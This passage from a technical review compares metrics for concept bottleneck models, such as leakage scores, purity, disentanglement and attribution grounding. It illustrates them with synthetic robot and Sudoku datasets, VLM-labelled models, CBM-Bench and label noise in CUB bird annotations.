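Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage differently, as the information that the learned scores add about the label when all the true concepts are already known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

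In the two-concept example this is 0, because the true concepts leave no uncertainty about the label. Parisini and colleagues count information in one score that belongs to another concept as leakage. Makonnen and colleagues count only information that is missing from the whole list of concepts, so their measure would be 0 for any model on a task that the listed concepts fully determine.

The measure was tested on constructed concept scores with an adjustable amount of leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. Some of the features produced the true concepts, and the rest could influence both the concept scores and the label. The two entropies were then estimated with trained classifiers. The estimated leakage mostly fell as the real leakage was reduced, but it varied with the choice of classifier and was occasionally negative, which is impossible for real leakage. Boosted trees gave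 the most reliable estimates.

### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

Parisini and colleagues also looked for pairs of trained models that ordinary scores can't distinguish. The table shows three such pairs, trained on constructed datasets. TabularToy has seven numerical inputs and three concepts. A larger λ gives the concept labels more weight in training. The last column shows how much less accurate a model's label predictor is, when given all the true concepts, than a label predictor trained on true concepts from the start.

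| Dataset | Model | Concept F1 | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0 |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Shapes3D | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Shapes3D | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

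The last model gets nearly every concept and every class right. But replacing its concept scores with the true values, which are the same after rounding, lowers its class accuracy to about 33%, because its label predictor had learned to rely on differences that rounding removes.

CTL and ICL together correctly identified the leakier model in all three pairs. The OIS estimates varied too much between repeated runs to tell the models apart, and NIS tended to be lower for the leakier models.

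Across many models trained on six constructed datasets, CTL's correlation with the accuracy lost ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, compared with 0.48 to 0.86 for ICL and 0.27 to 0.82 for OIS. CTL had a higher correlation than OIS on all six datasets, but ICL had a higher correlation than OIS on only three, so there is stronger evidence for replacing OIS with CTL than with ICL.

Parisini and colleagues also tested independently trained CBMs with hard scores, which they treat as free of leakage by construction. CTL and ICL were close to 0, but OIS was about as high as for some of the leaky models in the table. This fits with how OIS responds to noisy probes and to errors in the concept scores.

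They then deliberately introduced likely causes of leakage. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, a few of them on photographs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is useful when such concepts are missing. Using a linear label predictor for a task that requires a non-linear one increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage at first, but never to 0, and very large weights sometimes increased it again.

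Researchers haven't settled on one set of scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures leakage with OIS and NIS, while *CBM-Bench* uses CTL. *CBM-Bench* also reports "purity", but this is the gap between the best and second-best match for each concept, so it resembles MIG more than OIS.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

Most of these constructed datasets let researchers vary only one or two properties. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built two generators with many more controls.

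One generator draws cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. There are 7,680 different robots, defined by nine body parts. In the main version of the task, a closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points and elbows subtract 2. If the total is T, the robot is a Glorp with probability

σ(4.2 · (T − 16.5))

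A robot with 17 points is a Glorp with probability 0.89, and one with 18 points almost certainly is. A model given every feature can reach 99% accuracy. Researchers can change this rule, how common each kind of robot is, how sharp the pictures are, and how finely the concepts divide the body parts. They can also corrupt or remove concept labels, or describe the robots in text or a table instead of a picture.

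The other generator draws Sudoku boards with printed and handwritten digits. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and 3 × 3 block. A concept is true if its row, column or block contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. The generator makes invalid boards by swapping or duplicating some of the entries in valid ones.

In the Sudoku task, average concept accuracy can be high even when many boards contain an error. If errors are independent and each concept is wrong 1% of the time, 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept. At an error rate of 3%, the share rises to 56%. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the pictures less sharp, each concept detector became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half.

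The robots make it possible to study a missing concept. The training data contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and one list of concepts named just those six. The test data contained all ten, so 40% of the test robots had feet that no concept described. After the researchers corrected every listed concept, a CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. With a single concept for pointy feet in place of the six foot shapes, it classified 91% and 93% correctly. The researchers knew the labelling rule, so they could attribute the difference to the list of concepts. This is much harder with CUB, where nobody knows the exact rule connecting attributes to species.

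The vectors of a concept embedding model also contained information about the missing concept. A linear probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy feet from flat ones at least 99% of the time. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The vectors encoded the information differently for unfamiliar feet, so the model's label predictor made little use of it. An evaluator who had trained the probe only on familiar feet might have concluded that the information was absent.

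Skirzyński and colleagues intend the generators to be used to diagnose models, not to rank them. They expect a finding to apply to a real task only if the task shares the mechanism that produced the finding, and they warn that accuracy on real data may be lower.

### A near-zero score for concepts that the model does not use

Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of model trained on robots with the incomplete list of concepts. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM, an energy-based model, learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together.

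The last column shows the change in accuracy on the affected robots, in percentage points, when some of a model's concept scores were rounded to "present" or "absent" in a separate test. Rounding changes none of the model's answers about the concepts, but it removes any extra information in the scores.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0 |
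| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them may not be meaningful. ECBM shows the least leakage of the four models by these scores. Until someone intervenes, however, it predicts the label directly from the image, so its concept scores can be free of leakage because they play no part in the prediction. For the same reason, they don't explain why ECBM called a robot a Glorp.

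The standard CBM shows the opposite mismatch. Its CTL is about 30 times that of ECBM, but rounding its scores doesn't change its accuracy. Its label predictor apparently already works with rounded values, so the information that CTL measures in the scores doesn't affect the prediction.

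## Trained models scored on annotated images

Two recent studies each apply several metrics to one set of models and compare the results. Both use models trained on annotated images instead of constructed scores. One examines how VLM-supplied labels affect the concepts, and the other compares six models that learned from human labels.

### How well machine labels match human labels

In the 2026 journal version of their study, Debole and colleagues compared five models on detecting a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D, predicting a celebrity's gender in CelebA and naming a bird's species in CUB. A standard CBM was trained on the datasets' own concept labels. LaBo, Label-free CBM (LF-CBM) and VLG-CBM got their concepts from VLMs. The fifth model, called Naïve, was trained on answers to questions about images from the VLM LLaVA.

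They first compared the VLMs' labels with the datasets' labels. Each cell gives precision, then recall. Grounding DINO is the object detector that VLG-CBM uses.

| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The CelebA and CUB figures are probably averages over "present" and "absent". If so, guessing gives a recall of 0.5, and CLIP's labels for CUB are hardly better. CLIP also benefited from true labels, which Debole and colleagues used to convert its similarities into yes-or-no answers.

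Agreement was worst on Shapes3D, although its concepts are simple colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn images differ too much from the VLMs' training data. The good results on CUB may be due to the LLaVA prompt, which had a place for the image's class. All birds of a species share the same labels in CUB, so if the prompt named the species, LLaVA could have answered without using much detail from the image.

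### The LEAK score

Debole and colleagues devised their own leakage score, LEAK. It measures how much better the learned scores predict the task label than the true concepts do, starting with the concepts that should be least useful:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, weakest first.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the task label from the first ℓ learned scores, and another to predict it from the first ℓ true concepts.
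3. Subtract the second classifier's F1 from the first's to get gap_ℓ.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k and combine the gaps:

LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k·Z)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers that use true concepts, so LEAK runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three concepts, and the classifiers reach F1 scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with the true concepts but 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with the learned scores. The gaps are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and the negative gap counts as 0. Z is 0.5, so LEAK is 0.4 / (3 × 0.5), or about 0.27.

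In a test on constructed scores, LEAK was 0.02 for random scores and 0.001 for noisy copies of the true concepts. It was between 0.58 and 0.96 for scores that contained the task label, depending on the noise. For scores that mixed the concepts, it was about 0.6 whether the mixture made up a quarter of each score or all of it, so LEAK detected mixing but did not measure how much there was.

LEAK has two weaknesses on real data. A model whose scores predict the task poorly will get a low LEAK, as Debole and colleagues point out. The sorting step is also questionable for CUB, where the task label is one of 200 species. A correlation with the species number means little, because the numbering is arbitrary.

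### Good predictions from poor concepts

The table shows averages over five runs. OIS is the oracle impurity score, for which lower is better.

| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Standard CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| | Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
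| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | Standard CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
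| | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

LF-CBM has a task F1 of 0.96 on Shapes3D, almost as high as the standard CBM, but its concepts are far worse. One reason, shown in the importance matrix, is that the model's "green object" unit also helps to predict green floors, green walls and several lime-coloured things. This suggests that the unit responds to green anywhere in the picture. A label predictor can combine many such units to find a red pill, but a person who reads "green object" in an explanation will misunderstand what the model detected.

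On CelebA, all three established VLM-based models predict gender better than the standard CBM, but their concepts are again worse. The Naïve model's "wearing lipstick" unit is also important for predicting arched eyebrows, a pointy nose, rosy cheeks and necklaces. Many CelebA attributes are related to gender, so even blurred versions of them can be very useful for predicting it.

VLG-CBM on CUB is the main exception. Its labels agreed well with the human labels, and its concept scores were the closest to the standard CBM's.

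The LEAK of 0.99 for the Naïve model on CelebA looks doubtful. Every gap on CelebA was at least 0, so this value implies that classifiers using the model's scores had an average F1 of at least 0.99, even though most of them used only some of the 39 scores. Yet the model's own label predictor, the same kind of linear classifier with access to all 39, reached only 0.95.

The task F1 scores for CUB are lower than those in the original papers, which used far more concepts than the 112 used here: 370 for LF-CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. Some of the extra concepts cannot be seen in a photograph, such as "a loud, harsh cry", and one, "a trackpad or mouse", is unrelated to birds. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list carries more information about the species, whether or not the concepts mean anything.

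### Two columns that do not fit their definitions

An AUC of 0.17 for the Naïve model on Shapes3D would mean that its scores tend to be higher when a concept is absent. Reversing every score would give an AUC of 0.83. The 2025 preprint by Debole and colleagues has the same values, so if 0.17 is a mistake, it was already in the preprint.

The follow-up by Debole and colleagues, *Concepts Worth Having*, suggests an explanation. It reports ROC AUC for what seem to be the same models, as their task F1 and disentanglement are nearly identical in both papers. Each cell gives the journal's value, then the follow-up's.

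| Dataset | Concept values that are positive | Standard CBM | LaBo | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 14% | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.31, 0.72 | 0.31, 0.72 | 0.24, 0.68 |
| CelebA | 22% | 0.75, 0.93 | 0.38, 0.66 | 0.41, 0.68 | 0.32, 0.62 |
| CUB | 20% | 0.91, 0.97 | 0.25, 0.66 | 0.25, 0.45 | 0.79, 0.91 |

The journal's values would make sense as areas under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. For random scores, this area roughly equals the share of positives, and every value in the journal is above that share. This is an inference, because neither paper says the column shows this area. If it is right, the VLM-based concepts are poor but usually better than chance. LF-CBM on CUB remains odd, because its ROC AUC of 0.45 is slightly worse than chance.

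The impurity column has a similar problem. The original OIS compares AUCs from probes that use one score at a time, and takes a square root. The formula in both versions of the paper compares importance matrices and has no square root:

OIS = (2/k) · Σᵢⱼ (R_ij − R*_ij)²

R comes from the learned scores and R* from the true concepts. A probe can predict each true concept from itself, so R* should have 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If the importance for every concept in R were spread evenly over 42 units, this formula would give 1.95, but Debole and colleagues describe 1 as the worst case. The Naïve model on Shapes3D has a disentanglement of only 0.20, so its importance must be widely spread, yet its reported OIS is 0.16.

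The original formula fits the published values better. With 42 concepts, scores that reveal nothing about any concept would give an OIS of about 1/√42, or 0.15, if the true concepts were independent. The researchers may therefore have computed the original score and printed a different formula, but the published values aren't enough to confirm this. With either formula, inaccurate concepts raise OIS, so a high value here is not good evidence of hidden information.

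### Adding 340 labelled images

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues tested whether a few human labels could make up for the weaknesses of VLM labels. Their model, VH-CBM, uses the vectors that the VLM computes from images, but not the VLM's concept labels. For each concept, a Gaussian process predicts the value for a new image from labelled images with similar vectors and estimates the prediction's uncertainty.

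Training started with 40 labelled images. Each of five rounds then added labels for the concepts about which the model was most uncertain, equivalent to labelling 60 more images. The total is equivalent to 340 labelled images, which is 0.7% of the training images in Shapes3D and 7% in CUB. The table gives concept F1, averaged over "present" and "absent", followed by disentanglement.

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Skin lesions | CUB |
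|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 0.57, 0.28 | 0.58, 0.29 | 0.42, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.19 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54, 0.24 | 0.54, 0.22 | 0.42, 0.02 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| Standard CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.77, 0.63 | 0.60, 0.37 | 0.56, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.37 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled images | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.69, 0.40 | 0.67, 0.28 | 0.82, 0.56 |
| Standard CBM, all labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.65, 0.28 | 0.86, 0.75 |

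Even an ordinary CBM trained on 340 labelled images had better concepts than the VLM-based models on every dataset except CUB. VH-CBM improved on that CBM on every dataset. On CelebA, VH-CBM closed more than half of the F1 gap between LF-CBM and the fully labelled CBM, but only about a quarter of the disentanglement gap. On CUB, it had a higher F1 than VLG-CBM but a lower disentanglement score.

The improvement does not require a model trained on text. When Debole and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINOv3, which learns from images alone, F1 on CUB rose to 0.89 and disentanglement to 0.71. Choosing which concepts to label at random also worked nearly as well as choosing uncertain ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining true labels with good image vectors.

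They also measured calibration, which is how well a score works as a probability. Among images that score 0.8 for a concept, about 80% should show it. VH-CBM had a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04. The fully labelled CBM had an error of 0.38 on Shapes3D, despite an F1 of 0.99. F1 doesn't measure this error, because a score of 0.45 for an absent concept counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5.

### Six models trained on human labels

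*CBM-Bench* removes machine labelling as a source of error by comparing CBMs trained on human concept labels. The models use the same type of image network, and the results are averages over three runs. Three models have soft scores: a standard CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM) and MCBM, which adds noise to its scores during training. The other three pass hard concept values to the label predictor. AR-CBM predicts concepts one after another, using its earlier predictions. SCBM-G learns one set of correlations between concepts for the whole dataset, and SCBM-A estimates a separate set for each image.

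Besides CUB, the benchmark uses two datasets of labelled parts. PartImageNet has 24,067 images, 158 classes and 40 concepts, such as "fish fin" and "car side mirror". The version of Pascal-Part used here has 4,737 images, 20 classes and 89 concepts, with one labelled object per image. Each cell gives task accuracy, then concept accuracy.

| Model | Scores | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
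| Standard CBM | Soft | 70%, 95% | 71%, 99% | 80%, 96% |
| CEM | Soft | 73%, 96% | 75%, 98% | 81%, 96% |
| MCBM | Soft | 74%, 72% | 72%, 98% | 83%, 77% |
| AR-CBM | Hard | 72%, 96% | 9%, 98% | 58%, 97% |
| SCBM-A | Hard | 73%, 96% | 10%, 98% | 70%, 96% |
| SCBM-G | Hard | 73%, 96% | 10%, 98% | 52%, 96% |
| No concepts | None | 73% | 77% | 89% |

The concept accuracies are less impressive than they look because the average part appears in about 8% of PartImageNet's training images and 9% of Pascal-Part's. A model that always answered "absent" would be about 92% accurate on PartImageNet and 91% on Pascal-Part. MCBM does worse than this on Pascal-Part, yet it has the best task accuracy of the six. Its threshold might be badly placed, which would lower its concept accuracy without affecting a label predictor that uses the soft scores.

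PartImageNet gives unusually direct evidence of leakage. A classifier trained on the true yes-or-no concepts reaches only about 12% task accuracy, because many of the 158 classes have the same parts. The hard models score close to this limit. The soft models reach 71% to 75% with almost the same concept accuracy, so their concept scores must contain a lot of information about the class besides which parts are present.

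### Purity and the cost of hard scores

The benchmark's purity score starts with the variation of information between a true concept c and a learned score ĉ. This is the uncertainty that remains about each when the other is known:

VI = H(c | ĉ) + H(ĉ | c)

The agreement between a concept and a learned score is A = 1/(1 + VI), which is 1 for a perfect match. Purity is the difference between a concept's best and second-best agreement with the learned scores, averaged over concepts.

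Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. They also had almost no concept-task leakage (CTL), which is the information a learned score carries about the class beyond what its true concept provides. Using hard scores reduced task accuracy little or not at all on CUB, but greatly on the other two datasets. The conflict between purity and task accuracy therefore seems to depend on whether the concepts are sufficient for the task.

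The way purity is computed may explain part of the difference between hard and soft models. Suppose a soft score is always on the correct side of 0.5 but takes four equally likely values on each side. Unless the evaluator rounds the score first, H(ĉ | c) is 2 bits and A is 1/3, even if the variation is noise. A hard score that gives the same answers has an A of 1.

Purity also depends on how common the concepts are. With independent concepts and perfect hard scores, the second-best agreement is 1/(1 + 2) and purity is 0.67 if each concept is present in half the images. If each is present in 8%, the second-best agreement is 0.55 and purity is at most 0.45. *CBM-Bench* attributes low purity on the two part datasets to annotations that are hard to recover separately, but the rarity of the parts would lower it too.

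Giving concept labels more weight in training improved purity slightly, and every model had its highest purity at the largest weight tested. The extra weight also reduced leakage in the soft models on PartImageNet, but had little effect on it on CUB.

Another test removes concepts one at a time, starting with those that most affect the correct class, and measures the area under the curve of task accuracy as they are removed. A low value means the model relies on a few concepts. On CUB it was 0.07 to 0.11 for every model except CEM, which had 0.47, so CEM relies on many concepts. The hard models' values of about 0.01 on PartImageNet are less informative, because their accuracy was only about 10% before any concepts were removed.

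### Looking in the right place

A model can name a concept correctly while relying on the wrong part of the image. The Energy Pointing Game (EPG) tests for this with an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a concept score. Annotators have outlined the relevant region with a mask, and the score is

EPG = positive attribution inside the mask / all positive attribution

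If the pixels of a wing contribute 3 units to a "wing" score and the rest of the image contributes 7, EPG is 0.3. EPG depends on how the evaluator computes the attribution map. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the effect of a small change to that pixel on the score. Guided Grad-CAM combines the coarse Grad-CAM map with pixel-level detail.

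A map with the same value at every pixel would have an EPG equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. The last column shows this baseline, estimated from the average mask sizes in the training images. The other columns show the range over the six models.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 | about 0.12 |
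| PartImageNet | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 | about 0.07 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 | about 0.05 |

On Pascal-Part, two of the three methods give values close to those of a uniform map, although most of the models have a concept accuracy of 96% or 97%. The higher values on CUB are not necessarily better, because its masks appear to cover the whole bird, so a "red wing" unit that relied on the bill would still get full credit.

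Low EPG values can also come from the coarse resolution of the attribution method. For this type of network and image size, a Grad-CAM map usually has 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the image. The average left eyebrow in Pascal-Part covers 0.09% of the image. Even if all the attribution fell in the cell containing the eyebrow, EPG would be only about 0.04.

The ranking of models depends on the attribution method. On Pascal-Part, MCBM has the lowest EPG with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but the highest with Input×Gradient. The rankings from Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM have a correlation of 0.94 on this dataset, while those from Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient have a correlation of −0.37 (−0.03 on CUB). The evidence for weak grounding on small parts is therefore stronger than the evidence that any model is better grounded than another.

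The benchmark also measures semantic coherence, or how similar the highlighted regions look across images that show the same concept. It converts the regions to vectors with another image network and averages their similarity. The models scored 46% to 52% on CUB and 34% to 40% on Pascal-Part, with little difference between hard and soft models. A unit that always highlights the whole bird could also score well, because coherence does not require the region to be correct.

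### Which scores move together

Debole and colleagues computed rank correlations between their metrics over 75 training runs. Concept AUC had a correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with OIS. Disentanglement and OIS had a correlation of −0.73. These relationships also held within each dataset. The runs were five repeats of only 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the repeats gave very similar results, so they provide less evidence than 75 independent runs would.

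The three metrics agree partly because inaccurate concept scores raise OIS and, when concepts are correlated, also lower disentanglement. Poor results on all three may therefore reflect a single fault in these models, inaccurate concepts, rather than three separate faults.

Task F1, by contrast, rose with concept AUC on Shapes3D but fell as concept AUC rose on CelebA. Its overall correlation with LEAK was 0.64, partly because both values are high on CelebA and low on CUB. Debole and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 within CUB, but the averages give it little support, because LF-CBM has the second-highest task F1 on that dataset and one of the two lowest LEAK values.

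In *CBM-Bench*, concept accuracy is nearly the same for most models, so it can't explain their differences in purity, leakage or grounding. Models with higher purity tend to have lower leakage, mainly because hard models do well on both. The benchmark reports correlations between metrics separately for hard and soft models, but each group contains only three models. With three data points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time.

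The two studies are therefore compatible. When some models have accurate concepts and others don't, accuracy, disentanglement and OIS mostly give the same ranking. When concept accuracy is equally high across models, as in most of *CBM-Bench*, the other metrics can still differ between models, but part of the difference may come from the rarity of the concepts, the rounding of the scores or the choice of attribution map.

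## Errors in the ground-truth labels themselves

All the metrics so far treat the ground-truth labels as correct. If the labels are wrong, a good model can get a low score and a poor model a high one. The problem is best documented for CUB.

### One worker per photograph

Each CUB photograph got its 312 attribute labels from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues note that one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous (reddish-brown). Workers also rated how certain they were, on a four-step scale from not visible to definite.

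Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, which removes many individual labelling errors but also real differences between photographs. They acknowledge exceptions due to hidden parts, sex and age, but consider it mostly true that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing the species labels with the workers' original image labels for the usual 112 concepts. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers marked as definite discards nearly half the pairs and raises agreement only to about 84%. In roughly 64% of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent.

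The 82% agreement between image and species labels is only slightly above the 80% that always answering "absent" would give, since about 20% of CUB's concept values are positive. From these figures, we estimate that a detector that reproduced every image label exactly would have an F1 of only 0.60 when scored against the species labels, with true positives at about 13.5% of all pairs, false positives at 11.5% and false negatives at 6.5%.

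Trained CBMs, by contrast, agree with the species labels on about 95% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of a species, including concepts that the photograph doesn't show. In the extreme case, a model could identify the species, output that species' 112 values and reach 100% concept accuracy without detecting any of the individual concepts in the photograph.

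This argument is probably overstated, because workers' mistakes cause some of the disagreement. If a model correctly detected a red belly that a worker had wrongly marked as rufous, it would agree with the species label and not with the worker. This may have happened in the audit, where standard CBMs trained on image labels matched the species labels 84% of the time but other image labels only 80%. Averaging out workers' mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would relying on the species.

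### What label errors do to F1 and disentanglement

An invented example shows how different errors affect the metrics. It has two concepts, "red wing" and "black bill", each typical of half the birds. 80% of the birds belong to species that usually have both or neither, so the two concepts tend to occur together. In any one photograph, each concept independently has a 20% chance of differing from what is usual for the species.

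We compare two models with two units each. The detector's units show exactly what is visible in the photograph. The lookup model recognises the species and outputs that species' usual values. Each cell gives F1, then disentanglement. We use the weights of a linear probe as importances and assume plenty of images.

| Labels used for scoring | Detector | Lookup model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct image labels | 1, 1 | 0.80, 1 |
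| Image labels with 20% flipped at random | 0.80, 1 | 0.68, 1 |
| Species labels | 0.80, 0.11 | 1, 1 |

Random label flips lower F1 but not disentanglement. The probe for "red wing" makes more mistakes, but the unit that encodes bills can't help it predict the flipped labels, because the flips are unrelated to bills.

Species labels lower the detector's F1 by the same amount, but they also greatly reduce its disentanglement. The visible wing now predicts the "red wing" label imperfectly. As in the earlier example of wing and body length, the probe therefore also uses the correlated bill unit, giving it about 31% of the importance. With 112 concepts in 56 such pairs, however, disentanglement would be 0.87.

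The lookup model has a disentanglement of 1 in every row, so an evaluator can't tell from this metric that the model ignores wings and bills. With species labels, its F1 is also perfect, and the evaluator would prefer it to the detector on both metrics.

### How much the concepts explain

To find out whether real models resemble the lookup model, Saralajew and colleagues first measured how well the concepts alone identify a species. They trained a linear classifier, a small neural network and boosted trees on only the workers' image labels. The neural network did best, at 37.5%. The same 112 concepts identify the species almost perfectly when the species labels are used instead.

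Published CBMs and CEMs usually identify the species correctly in at least 70% of test images. Saralajew and colleagues caution that 37.5% is not a strict upper limit on accuracy, because the image labels are noisy and a model may extract graded information from a photograph that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as the exact shade of a wing. They treat 37% as the centre of a reference band, and a much higher accuracy as a reason to ask where the extra information comes from.

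Some of the information used for prediction bypasses the concept scores. A CEM trained on species labels was about 77% accurate, but a linear probe given only its concept scores reached 70%. With image labels, the CEM reached 68% and the probe 52%, and a probe on the CEM's internal vectors recovered the whole difference. For a standard CBM, the gap was 4 percentage points with species labels and 1 with image labels.

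The rest is in the concept scores themselves. Saralajew and colleagues built models in which each concept score comes from the best-matching location in the image, and varied how much of the image each location could draw on. A location in ResNet50, a common image network, can draw on most or all of the 224-pixel-wide image, while one in a BagNet network can draw on only a small square patch. All the models in the table learned only from species-level concept labels. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the species from the concept scores.

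| Network | Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to come from outside the patch that a local concept needs. However, some of the fall occurs because small patches make shapes and patterns hard to recognise, which makes the concept scores themselves worse. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that changing the network may change more than the patch size.

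They note that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference for what the true concepts support, but the model that reached 43% was trained on species labels, while the reference uses image labels. When they trained the BagNet-33 model on image labels, the probe reached only 25%.

Also training the BagNet-33 model to name the species added species information, which raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55%, but it lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

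Another source is the overall size of the scores. A standard CBM scores a concept by multiplying the concept's weights by a vector that describes the image, so a longer vector can raise many scores at once, whatever it contains. In a separate experiment, fixing the lengths of the vector and the weights cut species accuracy from 40% to 3%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 82%.

### Wing concepts found on the head

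Each BagNet-33 score comes from one patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could use the positions of 15 body parts marked in CUB to check whether it was the right patch. They counted a hit when the centre of the patch was within about 34 pixels of the relevant part, using only concepts that were present and correctly predicted.

| Part | Trained on species labels | Trained on image labels |
|---|---|---|
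| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A circle of that size covers about 7% of the image, so random guessing would find a given part about 7% of the time. With species labels, the model found tails and legs less often than that. It mostly used the head, which is very distinctive for species. Because the two models have the same design, this is good evidence that the labels make this shortcut more likely. Image labels reduce the shortcut, but the model still has trouble finding tails and legs, perhaps because they are small and near the edge.

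In another test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the image that a concept describes. The BagNet-33 model's score for the concept fell by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.36 more than when they blurred a random area. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.76, but blurring other parts lowered the scores for the corresponding concepts by only 0.14.

The blur lowered a CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, by just 0.03, hardly more than a random blur did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a person reading the concept scores would have had little idea why. The scale may partly explain the small fall, because a probability very close to 1 can stay there even when its logit drops a lot.

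### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Photographs of real birds can't fully separate a concept from the species, because nearly every blue jay has a blue crown. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) therefore contains generated images of familiar birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

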